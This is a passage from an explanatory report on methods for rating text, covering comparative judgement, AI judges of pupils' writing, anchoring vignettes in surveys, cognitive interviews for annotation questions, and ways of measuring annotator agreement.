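These figures are only rough guides. Kinnear and colleagues analysed 64 non-adaptive exercises and found that the number of comparisons per item explained just 28% of the variation in reliability. In three exercises, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. This is probably because tastes differ, as they may when annotators judge the tone of an answer or its stance on a contested issue.

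Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, rather than the usual 0.7. They split the judges in each non-adaptive exercise into two random groups and scored the items separately for each group. In 32 of the 35 cases where one group's reliability was above 0.8, its scores correlated above 0.7 with the other group's. Splitting the judges is also a useful check for annotation, because it shows directly whether different people would have produced similar scores.

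### Is comparing better or cheaper than marking?

The geography scores correlated at 0.63 with the original exam marks. Whitehouse and Pollitt call this very low, and contrast it with a correlation of 0.92 in an Australian study of stories by children aged six to twelve. But unreliable marks limit how high the correlation can be. If the marks had a reliability of 0.59, the expected correlation would be about 0.76 even if judges and markers had the same idea of quality.

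Several judges explained their choices by the strength of a student's argument, but the words "argue" and "argument" do not appear in the mark scheme. The judges may have noticed something valuable that the scheme left out, or they may have rewarded something the exam was not meant to test.

*The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) reviews studies by Jones and Inglis's research group, mostly in mathematics. Comparative judgement scores generally correlated modestly with existing tests and positively, often highly, with marks. In primary schools, pupils' scores for mathematical understanding also depended on how well they wrote. Annotators who compare AI answers for accuracy could likewise be rewarding good prose.

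*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys scored answers on a rubric (a list of criteria) and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, but the rubric scores barely recovered it. On US law exams, however, an AI judge that compared answers using a rubric did only as well as one that scored each answer by rubric.

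Comparative judgment's time savings are doubtful. A single comparison is quick, but each piece needs many. In Pollitt's 2012 trial, 54 judges made 8,161 comparisons of 1,000 pieces of primary school writing. According to Kelly and colleagues, the faster half of the judges averaged 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while marking a piece in detail would have taken an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. With about eight comparisons per piece, even the faster judges would have needed about 27 minutes per piece.

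Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges would need nearly 15 hours each to compare one essay from each of the exam's roughly 23,000 candidates. That estimate allows for only about one comparison per candidate. Their own exercise used about six comparisons per essay, and at that rate each judge would need about 88 hours.

### What judges attend to

Supporters of comparative judgment often argue that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one by one. Kelly and colleagues find this claim poorly supported for long texts. Thurstone's judges compared handwriting samples and short statements, which they could take in almost at once. A judge who reads two essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may measure both against a standard in her head, which the method was meant to avoid.

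In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten examiners think aloud as they ranked physical education exam scripts in sets of four. The examiners had instructions to make an overall judgment and not to re-mark the scripts. Nine evaluated all or nearly all of the questions, seven consulted the mark scheme, and three added up marks. One of those three ranked the scripts by their totals without comparing them.

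The examiners may have been more thorough because someone was watching. They were also experienced markers, and the exam consisted mostly of short answers, which are easy to mark. Judges of essays may work more holistically. Still, the study shows that asking people for a comparison doesn't ensure that they make one. An annotator may instead privately rate each answer separately, giving them a 7 and a 6, and then report the first as better.

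Kelly and colleagues also criticise the claim that comparative judgment is valid simply because it combines experts' views. Researchers seldom define who counts as an expert, and a pupil who appeals against a grade gets no explanation beyond a list of wins and losses. Jones and Inglis agree that this claim would be a weak basis for reform, but deny that they ever relied on it, and point to their empirical tests. In some of these tests, people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and their scores correlated only modestly with those of mathematicians. Comparative judgment therefore still requires judges who know the subject.

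### Finding inconsistent judges

The statistical model can identify judges whose choices are unusual. For each comparison it gives a probability P that the judge will choose the first essay. If x is 1 when she does and 0 when she doesn't, her misfit is

Weighted mean square = Σ(x − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

The sums include all the judge's comparisons. A value of 1 means her choices vary as much as the model predicts. If she picks an essay with only a 10% chance of winning, she adds 0.81 to the numerator and 0.09 to the denominator, so a few such choices raise the value.

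In the geography exercise, one judge clearly misfitted and three others were borderline. Three of these four had no relevant examining experience, and two taught only younger students. Judges with more misfit also tended to be slower (correlation of 0.60). This result is tentative because there were only 23 judges, but it suggests that speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. Speed may be a better sign among annotators who earn more by working faster.

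A judge flagged for misfit disagrees with the others but may still be right. Kelly and colleagues see a contradiction in valuing a range of expert views while removing experts who differ. In a study they describe, students and teachers judged the same reports of a chemistry experiment. The students mainly rewarded factual recall and the teachers scientific explanation, but each group was consistent, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.87. A misfit check within either group would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, annotators could all agree on a standard that specialists would reject, so a developer needs to have specialists judge some of the same pairs.

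An analyst can give less reliable judges less weight instead of removing them. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI judges by adding a term for each judge's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. This method ranked texts better than simple averaging did. The reliability estimates also correlated strongly with how consistent each judge's choices were across sets of three items. However, a consistent judge with unusual standards could still lose influence.

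### AI judges of pupils' writing

No More Marking now uses AI judges alongside teachers. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports a trial with 5,251 pupils aged 11 to 12 from 44 schools. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, teachers agreed with one another 87% of the time.

A later assessment covered about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils aged 11 to 14 from 177 schools. According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, teachers made 133,983 decisions and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements were 15 points or smaller on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 were larger than 80 points. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports lower agreement, 77%, in a history trial.

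All these results come from No More Marking, which sells the service. The percentages also depend on how close in quality the paired texts are. Two independent judges will agree on about 96% of decisions if the better text wins 98% of the time, but on only 57% if it wins 69% of the time. The gap between 81% and 87% could therefore be partly due to different pairs.

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who work for the company, say its AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the scores valid, since an AI that merely measured length would also be very consistent. As further evidence, they report that AI scores rise with pupils' age as expected. They have yet to compare the scores with outside tests of reading or mathematics, or to find out whether teaching will change once pupils know an AI is judging them.

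Other organisations have tested AI on ordinary marking. In New Zealand, the research organisation NZCER reviewed a system that marks school writing by rubric. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that the system gave the same score as a human on 79.6% of rubric elements. Results were less encouraging in a test described by the University of Cambridge, in which three leading AI models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The models gave middling marks to nearly everything, so they were least accurate on the best and worst essays. This may be a reason to have AI judges compare texts, since a comparison leaves no room for a middling mark, but the test did not include comparisons.

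No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments and teachers 10%, so that teachers see every piece of writing twice. This implies that each piece appears in about 20 comparisons. Two human judgments are too few to check an individual pupil's score, because a reliability of 0.70 requires at least ten. Across thousands of pupils, though, the human judgments can reveal a general fault in the AI judges.

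Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, also reads the texts on which teachers and the AI disagree most. She finds that the teacher has usually pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. A developer could review the largest disagreements between annotators and an AI judge in the same way. This would catch slips and misreadings, but not a bias that the annotators and the judge share, such as a preference for longer answers.

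## Cross-country surveys and anchoring vignettes

In June 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five options ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) argued that the two groups meant different things by the same options.

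To measure this difference, they had respondents read short descriptions of five fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, and rate each person on the same scale. All five lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Moses has the same amount of say whoever rates him, so if two groups rate him differently, they are probably using the scale differently. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than his.

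Allowing for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans before the correction and 0.36 below them after it. General knowledge of the two countries is only a loose check on this result, but a second example could be checked against an eye chart. Chinese respondents rated their own eyesight higher than Slovak respondents rated theirs, but did worse on the chart. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two groups in the right order.

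### Recoding a rating against two vignettes

The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to the person's own ratings of the vignettes. Two vignettes give five positions:

1. below the lower vignette
2. equal to the lower vignette
3. between the two
4. equal to the upper vignette
5. above the upper vignette

Suppose two annotators rate different answers but the same two vignettes. The first rates her answer 4 and the vignettes 3 and 5, so her answer falls between the vignettes, at position 3. The second rates his answer 3 and the vignettes 2 and 3, so his answer ties with the higher vignette, at position 4. His answer therefore has a higher position than hers despite its lower raw rating.

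King and colleagues also describe a linear version for continuous ratings without noise. If y is the rating of the target and z₁ and z₂ are the ratings of the vignettes, then

Corrected rating = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

The first answer gets (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5 and the second gets (3 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 1. Two vignettes are enough here because each rater has only two unknowns, leniency and stretch.

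With only five options, the recoded order is likely, but not certain, to be right. Suppose the vignettes have qualities of 0 and 1, and the second annotator gives a 3 to anything between 0.4 and 1.6. His answer could then have a quality of 0.5 while hers has 0.8.

People also give vignettes equal ratings or put them in the wrong order, which leaves several possible positions for the target. This must have happened often in the 2002 survey, because the estimated levels of the five vignettes were in the expected order but close together compared with the noise in people's perceptions. Based on those estimates, a respondent would see Moses as having more say than Alison about 28% of the time.

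### Estimating thresholds for each country

The second version of the method is a threshold model in which the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics V_i, such as country, age and education:

τ_i,1 = γ_1 V_i

τ_i,k = τ_i,k−1 + e^(γ_k V_i)

The exponential is always positive, so it keeps the thresholds in order. The vignette ratings determine the γ's, and the model uses the resulting thresholds to interpret people's self-ratings. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.06 standard deviations lower in China than in Mexico. This gap was larger than the gap in actual say, so the Chinese respondents chose higher options even though they had less say.

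Only some respondents need to rate the vignettes, which makes the survey cheaper. However, the model assigns the same thresholds to people with the same recorded characteristics, so it corrects comparisons between groups but doesn't account for individual habits in using the scale.

### Two assumptions that often fail

Both versions assume response consistency, meaning that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the target. Someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes might break this assumption by applying a higher standard for "a lot of say" to herself than to them.

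Anchoring vignettes also rely on vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. While preparing questions on health, King and colleagues considered describing a person who can run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

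Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, devised a test for each assumption. If vignette equivalence holds, the perceived difference between two vignettes should not vary systematically with respondents' characteristics. To test response consistency, they used objective measures of health to estimate the thresholds people apply to themselves, and compared these with the thresholds from the vignettes. The method can fail even within one country. Among older people in England, Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected both assumptions for physical and cognitive functioning, although response consistency for cognition passed a weaker test.

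Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, ran similar tests on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, even though the average vignette ratings were in the expected order almost everywhere, which researchers often take as reassurance. One vignette about difficulty moving around averaged 3.59 out of 5 at the site in Ghana and 2.61 at the site in Indonesia. The correction would attribute this whole difference to thresholds, although people may have imagined different degrees of disability.

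Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not be used to compare these countries, which may be too strong. They tested vignette equivalence on about 9,000 people per topic, enough to detect violations too small to matter. Leaving the ratings uncorrected also assumes that everyone has the same thresholds, which is probably further from the truth than vignette equivalence. The tests show that the correction is imperfect without showing that it is worse than none.

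Correcting individual scores is harder to defend than correcting country averages, because a person may rate the same vignette differently on another day. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* compares people's ratings of identical vignettes at two times. It treats the method's reliability as unconfirmed if each person's two ratings agree poorly, even when the group's average stays the same. These random errors partly cancel in a country's average but carry over into one person's corrected score.

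### What happened in PISA

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds and asks them about their schools and themselves. Within countries, students who report more motivation do better in mathematics, but countries with higher average reported motivation do worse. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) describes a 2012 field trial in which correcting the self-reports with vignettes made the correlation between countries positive too.

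He and colleagues then analysed the main 2012 survey, with 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Students rated three fictional teachers, described in vignettes, before rating their own teacher's support. Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia had the highest raw scores. After the researchers used two of the vignettes to correct the scores, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan. They interpret the change as a correction for modest answers in Asian countries.

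But many students put the teachers in the wrong order, with the share ranging from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. These students had lower mathematics scores and came from poorer backgrounds on average, which suggests satisficing. The wording may also explain some of these answers. The most supportive teacher differed from the middle one only in setting homework every other day instead of once a week, and a student could reasonably consider less homework more supportive.

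The corrected correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Students in countries with high mathematics scores judged the worst fictional teachers more strictly (correlations of 0.65 and 0.72 for the two sets of vignettes). Because strict vignette ratings raise a student's corrected rating of her own teacher, the correction would make the correlation with mathematics scores more positive even if students rated their own teachers at random. The same doubt may apply to *Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom* (2018), which used the threshold version on PISA data and reports much better correlations between countries' classroom management and outside variables.

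Higher reliability after correction is also weak evidence that the correction works. *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports* (von Davier, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that recoding raises Cronbach's alpha even for random answers, because it compares all of a person's answers with the same vignette ratings. Suppose everyone answers four questions at random on a five-point scale, and half rate the vignettes 1 and 2 while the other half rate them 4 and 5. The recoded answers average 4.2 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, and alpha rises from zero to 0.81. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* found better reliability after correcting answers from Rwanda and the Philippines, but this effect makes the improvement hard to interpret.

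Countries also appear to differ in how readily people choose the ends of a scale. He and colleagues found that students' vignette ratings varied more in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uneasy a society is with the unknown (correlations up to 0.55). They interpret this variation as a sign of extreme responding. But for the vignette with the 0.55 correlation, the variation correlated even more strongly with mathematics scores (−0.74), so some of it may come from students misreading the description.

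Two other works suggest more cautious approaches. *Anchoring vignette*, a thesis with samples from China and the United States, found that vignettes were less effective against bias than forced-choice questions, which prevent some of it. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* applies vignettes in nine European countries to find where people use a scale differently. A vignette can be a useful warning sign even when it isn't clear whether the thresholds or the readings differ.

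### When annotators would need vignettes

Survey researchers need vignettes because respondents rate themselves, so no two respondents rate the same person. Annotators can all rate the same model answers, so a developer can see directly whether one annotator gives lower ratings than the rest. If these calibration answers look like any others, annotators have no reason to apply a different standard to them, so response consistency is a safer assumption than in surveys. Vignette equivalence can still fail, since two people may read the same answer differently.

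Vignettes matter most when groups of annotators share no items, for instance when Brazilians rate answers in Portuguese and Kenyans rate answers in Swahili. The developer could translate some answers for both groups, but a translation may sound ruder or clumsier than the original. The developer could instead describe an answer, for example "It gives the correct dose but doesn't mention that the drug is dangerous with alcohol." A description probably translates more faithfully, but annotators may judge it more harshly than the answer itself, where they would have to notice the omission. Vignettes should also work better with factual faults than with faults of tone, because ideas of politeness differ between countries.

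The vignettes should describe answers near the points where the groups' thresholds are likely to differ. An answer that everyone rates 1 does not help identify who is strict. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, used four vignettes for a five-point scale, each meant to fall between two neighbouring options.

### What each correction can erase

A simple way to use calibration items is to work out how far an annotator's ratings of them are, on average, from the group's, and subtract that difference from all her ratings. A precise estimate takes more than a few items. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, the estimate of her leniency has a standard error of 0.45 points with five items and 0.22 with twenty. If most of the items are medical answers, and she rates these low because they leave out risks, the correction would raise her ratings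 of recipes too, as if she were strict about everything. Using a mixture of items that resembles the rest of the work makes this error less likely.

Standardising needs no shared items. The analyst subtracts each annotator's average rating and divides by the standard deviation of her ratings:

Standardised rating = (rating − her average) / her standard deviation

Standardising each annotator's ratings is reasonable when annotators get random samples from the same set of answers. When comparing languages, it can erase the difference the developer is looking for. If a model's answers average 4.2 in Portuguese and 2.8 in Swahili because the model is worse at Swahili, both averages become zero. Standardising also erases an annotator's sincere view that most answers on a subject are unacceptable. If she saw only answers of similar quality, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences.

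Modelling each annotator's thresholds is the most flexible of the three methods. It can adjust for differences in the quality of the answers each annotator saw, as long as there is enough overlap between annotators. But the usual models assume each answer has a single true quality, so if some annotators find blunt answers rude and others find them refreshingly clear, they count the disagreement partly as severity and partly as noise. Modelling this disagreement separately requires a term for how each person or group reads particular answers, like the one in the labelling equation from Chew and colleagues.

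These corrections change the level and spread of an annotator's ratings but not the order in which she ranks the answers, so they do little harm when a developer only compares answers rated by the same person.

Ratings alone often can't show whether an annotator is strict or has a real objection. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) therefore also asked annotators to explain their ratings. GPT-4 then used each rating, its explanation and a rubric to assign a new score from 0 to 100. The new scores were close to those experts produced from the same material, but the overall correlation between annotators did not change. We would expect this if much of their disagreement was real, but it could also mean that the explanations contained too little information to correct the scores.

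### Anchors for AI judges

No published study appears to have used anchoring vignettes, under that name, with annotators or AI judges. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) comes closest by using answers known to be right or wrong to fix the two ends of the AI judges' scale. Without access to the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

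The researchers set the scale using the second set of ratings, which separates good answers from bad ones more clearly. However, the judges rated the experimental answers without seeing the correct answer. This puts response consistency at risk, because a judge that can check an answer may use the scale differently from one that can't.

Other researchers give AI judges examples that already have scores, to try to change the judges' thresholds rather than measure them as vignettes do. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used sentences that human raters agreed on and placed near the labelled points of a seven-point scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) had the judge score one example itself and then showed it that score while it rated other answers.

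*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used items that people had already rated to compare adjusting an AI judge's scores afterwards with showing the judge those items as examples. Adjusting the scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 items, and showing examples worked better. A typical survey therefore probably has too few vignettes to recalibrate an AI judge by adjusting its scores.

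## Interviews that test questions before use

Survey researchers test draft questions with cognitive interviews, in which people answer the questions and say how they understood them. Vignettes and calibration answers can show that two annotators use a question differently, but not what each of them thinks it means. Annotation projects usually test their guidelines by measuring how often annotators agree, which can miss a misunderstanding that annotators share.

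### How a cognitive interview runs

The method comes from Herbert Simon's research on problem solving, in which people said their thoughts aloud as they worked. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) explains that the method assumes answering a question leaves traces in working memory that people can describe without much distortion. Survey researchers added probes, which are follow-up questions about an answer. The interviewer scripts some in advance, such as "What does 'harmful' mean to you here?", and improvises others when an answer sounds odd.

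Probes are especially useful because misreadings are harder to notice than confusion. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) note that people get stuck on a question they can't understand but simply answer one they misunderstand. They suggest that thinking aloud may be better at revealing trouble with memory, while probes may be better at revealing words that people misinterpret.

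After a few interviews, the researcher rewrites the question and tests the new wording on other people. In his 2005 textbook on the method, Gordon Willis recommends working in rounds like this.

### One question about harm, in three versions

Suppose a developer wants annotators to flag responses that could get someone hurt, and drafts the yes/no question "Is this response harmful?" An interviewer tests the question on eight people, using two exchanges. In one, a user asks whether he can take two cold remedies together, and the model cheerfully tells him he can, without mentioning that both contain paracetamol. In the other, a user asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing, and the model refuses to help.

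One man answers "no" for the response about cold remedies, saying it is friendly and has nothing nasty in it. When the interviewer asks her scripted question about the word "harmful", he says he took it to mean rude or hateful. She then improvises a second probe, asking what might happen if the user followed the advice. He says that would depend on what is in the remedies, but he had assumed another question would cover accuracy.

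A woman answers "yes" for the refusal. When the interviewer asks what in the response led her to that answer, she says that the man making the request wants to spy on his girlfriend, so she was judging the request rather than the response. In a spreadsheet of ratings, her "yes" would have looked like carelessness, and the male participant's "no" would have looked like ignorance of medicine.

The developer's second version reads "Judge only the model's response. If someone acted on it, how likely is it that a person would be seriously hurt?" The options run from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely", with a separate "cannot tell". Raters now judge whether the response is insulting or hateful in another question. In the next round, an interviewee rates a caramel recipe "very likely" because a child might try it, so the developer begins the third version with "If an adult did what this response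 suggests".

Badly chosen probes can produce evidence of problems that don't exist. If the interviewer asked "Did you notice that the advice is dangerous?", some people would agree to be polite, and the developer might try to fix a misunderstanding that nobody had. Yan and colleagues cite work by Frederick Conrad and Johnny Blair arguing that many problems found in cognitive interviews may be false alarms.

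### How many interviews are enough

Willis defends small samples because one interview can be enough to expose a fault in a question. Blair and Conrad reply that nobody knows in advance whether that interview will be the fifth or the fiftieth. They took 60 questions from established surveys, deliberately damaged the wording of each, and had ten interviewers conduct 90 interviews. Coders found 210 different problems in the recordings. The researchers then drew random sets of interviews to see how many of these problems they would have found with fewer interviews.

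Five interviews found 47 problems on average, less than a quarter of the total. Ten found about a third, 20 found half, and 50 found 80%. The problems that experts considered most damaging tended to turn up earlier, but about a fifth of them still had less than an even chance of being found in 25 interviews.

Blair and Conrad also give a formula for the chance of finding a particular problem at least once in n interviews:

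P = 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ

Here p is the share of interviews in which the problem occurs, and d is the chance that the interviewer notices it when it does. The table shows the results if interviewers notice half of all occurrences.

| Share of people with the problem | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 50 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
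| 30% | 56% | 80% | 96% | over 99% |

The experiment may exaggerate the need for large samples. False alarms accumulate as interviews continue, so some of the problems found late may not have been real. Most of the interviewers were new to the method, and the experts agreed poorly on how much damage each problem would do (their ratings had an average correlation of 0.23).

A rare misreading is no easier to find in an annotation form, which has far fewer than 60 questions, because the formula applies to each problem separately. Ten interviews should usually reveal a misreading shared by 30% of annotators if the sample answers bring it out. A developer therefore needs varied sample answers as well as enough people. In the invented example, the woman's habit of judging the request showed up only because the interviewer included a refusal.

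### When tests of a question disagree

Yan and colleagues compared cognitive interviews with other ways of evaluating questions. They used 15 questions in five groups of three, and the three questions in each group asked about the same thing in different words. Four experts rated the questions, and 45 people took part in interviews. Using data from two large web surveys, the researchers measured validity by how closely answers to each question correlated with answers to a related one. They also used latent class analysis, which estimates a question's error rate from the pattern of answers to all three versions.

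Questions that caused more trouble in the interviews tended to have lower validity in the surveys (a correlation of −0.56). This supports interviewing, but with only 15 questions, the true correlation could be from about −0.07 to −0.83. Experts' criticisms did not predict low validity. Questions the experts criticized more tended to have higher error rates in the latent class analysis (0.53), while questions that caused more trouble in the interviews tended to have lower error rates (−0.57).

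The interviewers also disagreed. Among the three who did the most interviews, the problem rates for each question correlated at only 0.14 to 0.33 between pairs of them. Chance explains part of this, because each interviewed different people and some interviewed only seven.

In one group of questions, about neighbours, the researchers made one version deliberately vague by asking whether people nearby were willing to help "other people" instead of "their neighbors". This version did worst only in the interviews, where 40% of interviewees had trouble with it, compared with 27% and 21% for the other two. With about 15 people per question, that gap could be chance. In the surveys, the vague question was about as valid as the others, and one of the clearer questions had the lowest reliability.

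Yan and colleagues recommend using several methods together. *How Do Question Evaluation Methods Compare in Predicting Problems* (2018) tested how well five methods predicted missing answers, slow responses and other signs of trouble in real surveys, and the results partly supported this advice.

### What interviews leave open

Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a misreading is. If 5 of 15 interviewees misread a question, the share among all annotators could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, even if the 15 were a random sample, which they seldom are.

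Interviews also do not establish that a new wording gives better data. Yan and colleagues summarize a 2004 experiment in which Barbara Forsyth, Jennifer Rothgeb and Willis randomly assigned original and revised questions in a telephone survey. Interviewers reported that the revised questions caused fewer problems for respondents but more for interviewers. Missing answers did not fall significantly. In another 2004 study, three teams tested and revised the same questionnaire, and only one team's revision caused fewer problems than the original in later interviews. After rewriting a question, a developer should therefore run a split-ballot experiment with annotators and compare the ratings from both versions with careful judgments by specialists.

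*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers. The reasons people gave for their ratings matched the qualities they perceived in the answers. But their stated priorities had, on average, almost no relation to how much weight their ratings gave to features measured from the text. Interviewers will probably learn more by asking annotators about the answer on the screen than by asking what they generally value.

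### Pilots and written probes

After the interviews, survey researchers often try the questionnaire on a small group and check response times and the rate of "don't know" answers. In their 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues suggest doing the same with labelling forms. *Practical Considerations in Sample Size Selection for Behavior Coding Pretests*, a US Census Bureau document, quotes survey researcher Seymour Sudman's rule that 20 to 50 cases are usually enough to find the major flaws, but notes that experts' advice varies widely.

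An annotation pilot would probably need more ratings than that. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" when they could, and at that rate 50 ratings would produce one or two such answers. Seeing which texts get these answers can still be informative. In another study Eckman and colleagues cite, annotators marked themselves uncertain more often on some kinds of text, and a model also had more trouble with those texts.

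Response times can reveal annotators who answer too quickly to have read the text, and questions that take unexpectedly long to answer. But neither response times nor a "don't know" option would identify an annotator who thinks "harmful" means rude, because he would answer promptly and see no reason to choose "don't know".

Web probing can catch such cases by putting the probes in the online form itself. GESIS, a German social science institute, states in guidelines cited by *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) that the purpose of web probing is to assess the validity of survey questions. After one randomly chosen rating, an annotation form could show each annotator a text box asking what she took "harmful" to mean.

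Written probes can be given to enough people to estimate how common a misreading is. If 60 of 200 annotators read "harmful" as "rude", the estimate is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. But some people will type only a word or two, and nobody can follow up on a vague answer, so interviews are better for discovering the possible readings.

### Revising guidelines until annotators agree

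Annotation projects more often pilot their guidelines by having several people label the same small batch. The researchers measure agreement, discuss the disagreements, revise the guidelines and try another batch. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements by people seeking emotional support into nine categories of psychological defence. They labelled ten conversations in each of four rounds, and met after each round to review disagreements and update the guidelines. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) rose from 0.43 in the second round, after the researchers had simplified the procedure, to 0.64 in the third and 0.67 in the fourth.

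In the main task, kappa was 0.64. But both annotators now saw suggested labels from the same software, so they may have agreed partly because they accepted the same suggestions. Eckman and colleagues note that labellers can become too trusting of suggested labels.

Other projects use short practice rounds. Annotators for *Human or Machine?* (2026) rated trial batches of five conversations to reach a consistent understanding of the criteria, and *QFrBLiMP* (2025) used 15 practice items to train annotators and adjust the guidelines.

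When annotators explain their disagreements in a meeting, they give much the same information as in a cognitive interview, but only about the items on which they disagreed. If both annotators read "harmful" as "rude", they will agree that the advice about cold remedies is harmless, and nobody will discuss it.

Revising a question to increase agreement between annotators can also make the labels less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and each annotator correctly labels 85% of the harmful responses and 85% of the harmless ones, making errors independently of the others. Two annotators will agree on about 75% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.38. To reduce disagreement, the developer adds a rule that a response is harmful if it names a drug or a weapon. Everyone can apply this rule identically, so kappa rises to 1. But if the rule mislabels 12 harmful responses and 8 harmless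 ones, accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

The loss is larger when the developer combines several labels. Under the original guidelines, a majority vote of three annotators would be right about 94% of the time, because their errors are independent. Under the new rule they all make the same errors, so the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Removing people or ratings that disagree raises agreement without changing the guidelines. *CIG* (2026), a study of how much each remark adds to a discussion, dropped 10 of its 88 annotators for consistently low agreement with their peers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments of each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed most. Such selection makes even random ratings look more consistent. On a four-point scale, two people rating at random will agree 25% of the time, but at least two out of three will agree 62.5%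 of the time.

Whether such screening harms validity depends on whose judgment the labels should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so agreement with them was close to what they wanted to measure. If a developer wants to know what users in general prefer, the same rule would screen out users who disagree with the researchers.

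Ghafouri and colleagues draw a related distinction between annotators who disagree because they hold different values and those who disagree because they read the question differently. A developer might train models that adapt to different users in the first case, but should fix the question in the second. To tell the cases apart, the researchers suggest studying how annotators interpret the criteria, among other methods.

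### Interviews with annotators in 2025 and 2026

No annotation project from these two years appears to have published cognitive interviews about its rating question, so we have no before-and-after results. Developers may conduct such interviews privately. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues list pretesting protocols for labelling forms among the things machine learning still lacks.

The closest published studies used interviews for other purposes. For *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025), researchers interviewed people for 30 minutes each after they had corrected a model's word-by-word linguistic annotations, asking about the software and how they worked. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chat they had just had with a model. The researchers compared people's answers with the ratings they gave,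 which could help explain a puzzling score, but did not test how people understood the rating question.

Some researchers are trying to replace interviewees with language models. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes a study that simulated cognitive interviews to adapt American survey questions for South Africa, with promising results and some pitfalls. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) points out that agreement with existing human answers may overstate how well a model handles new questions. It proposes having simulated respondents rank candidate questions and registering the predictions in advance. Such simulations might find an ambiguous word cheaply, but researchers still need real annotators to learn how many of them misread it.

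## Audits of human evaluation in text generation research

Long before chatbots, researchers had people rate computer-written text on forms much like those annotators use now. Several groups have audited the published papers to see what these researchers asked raters and how much of it they reported.

### How an audit works

Auditors choose papers by a fixed rule, record the same facts about each one, and count the results. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, started with all 578 papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the main conference on text generation and a European workshop that later merged with it. They skimmed the section headings and searched for words such as "human" and "subject", which left 217 papers. They read these more closely and found that 165 included a human evaluation.

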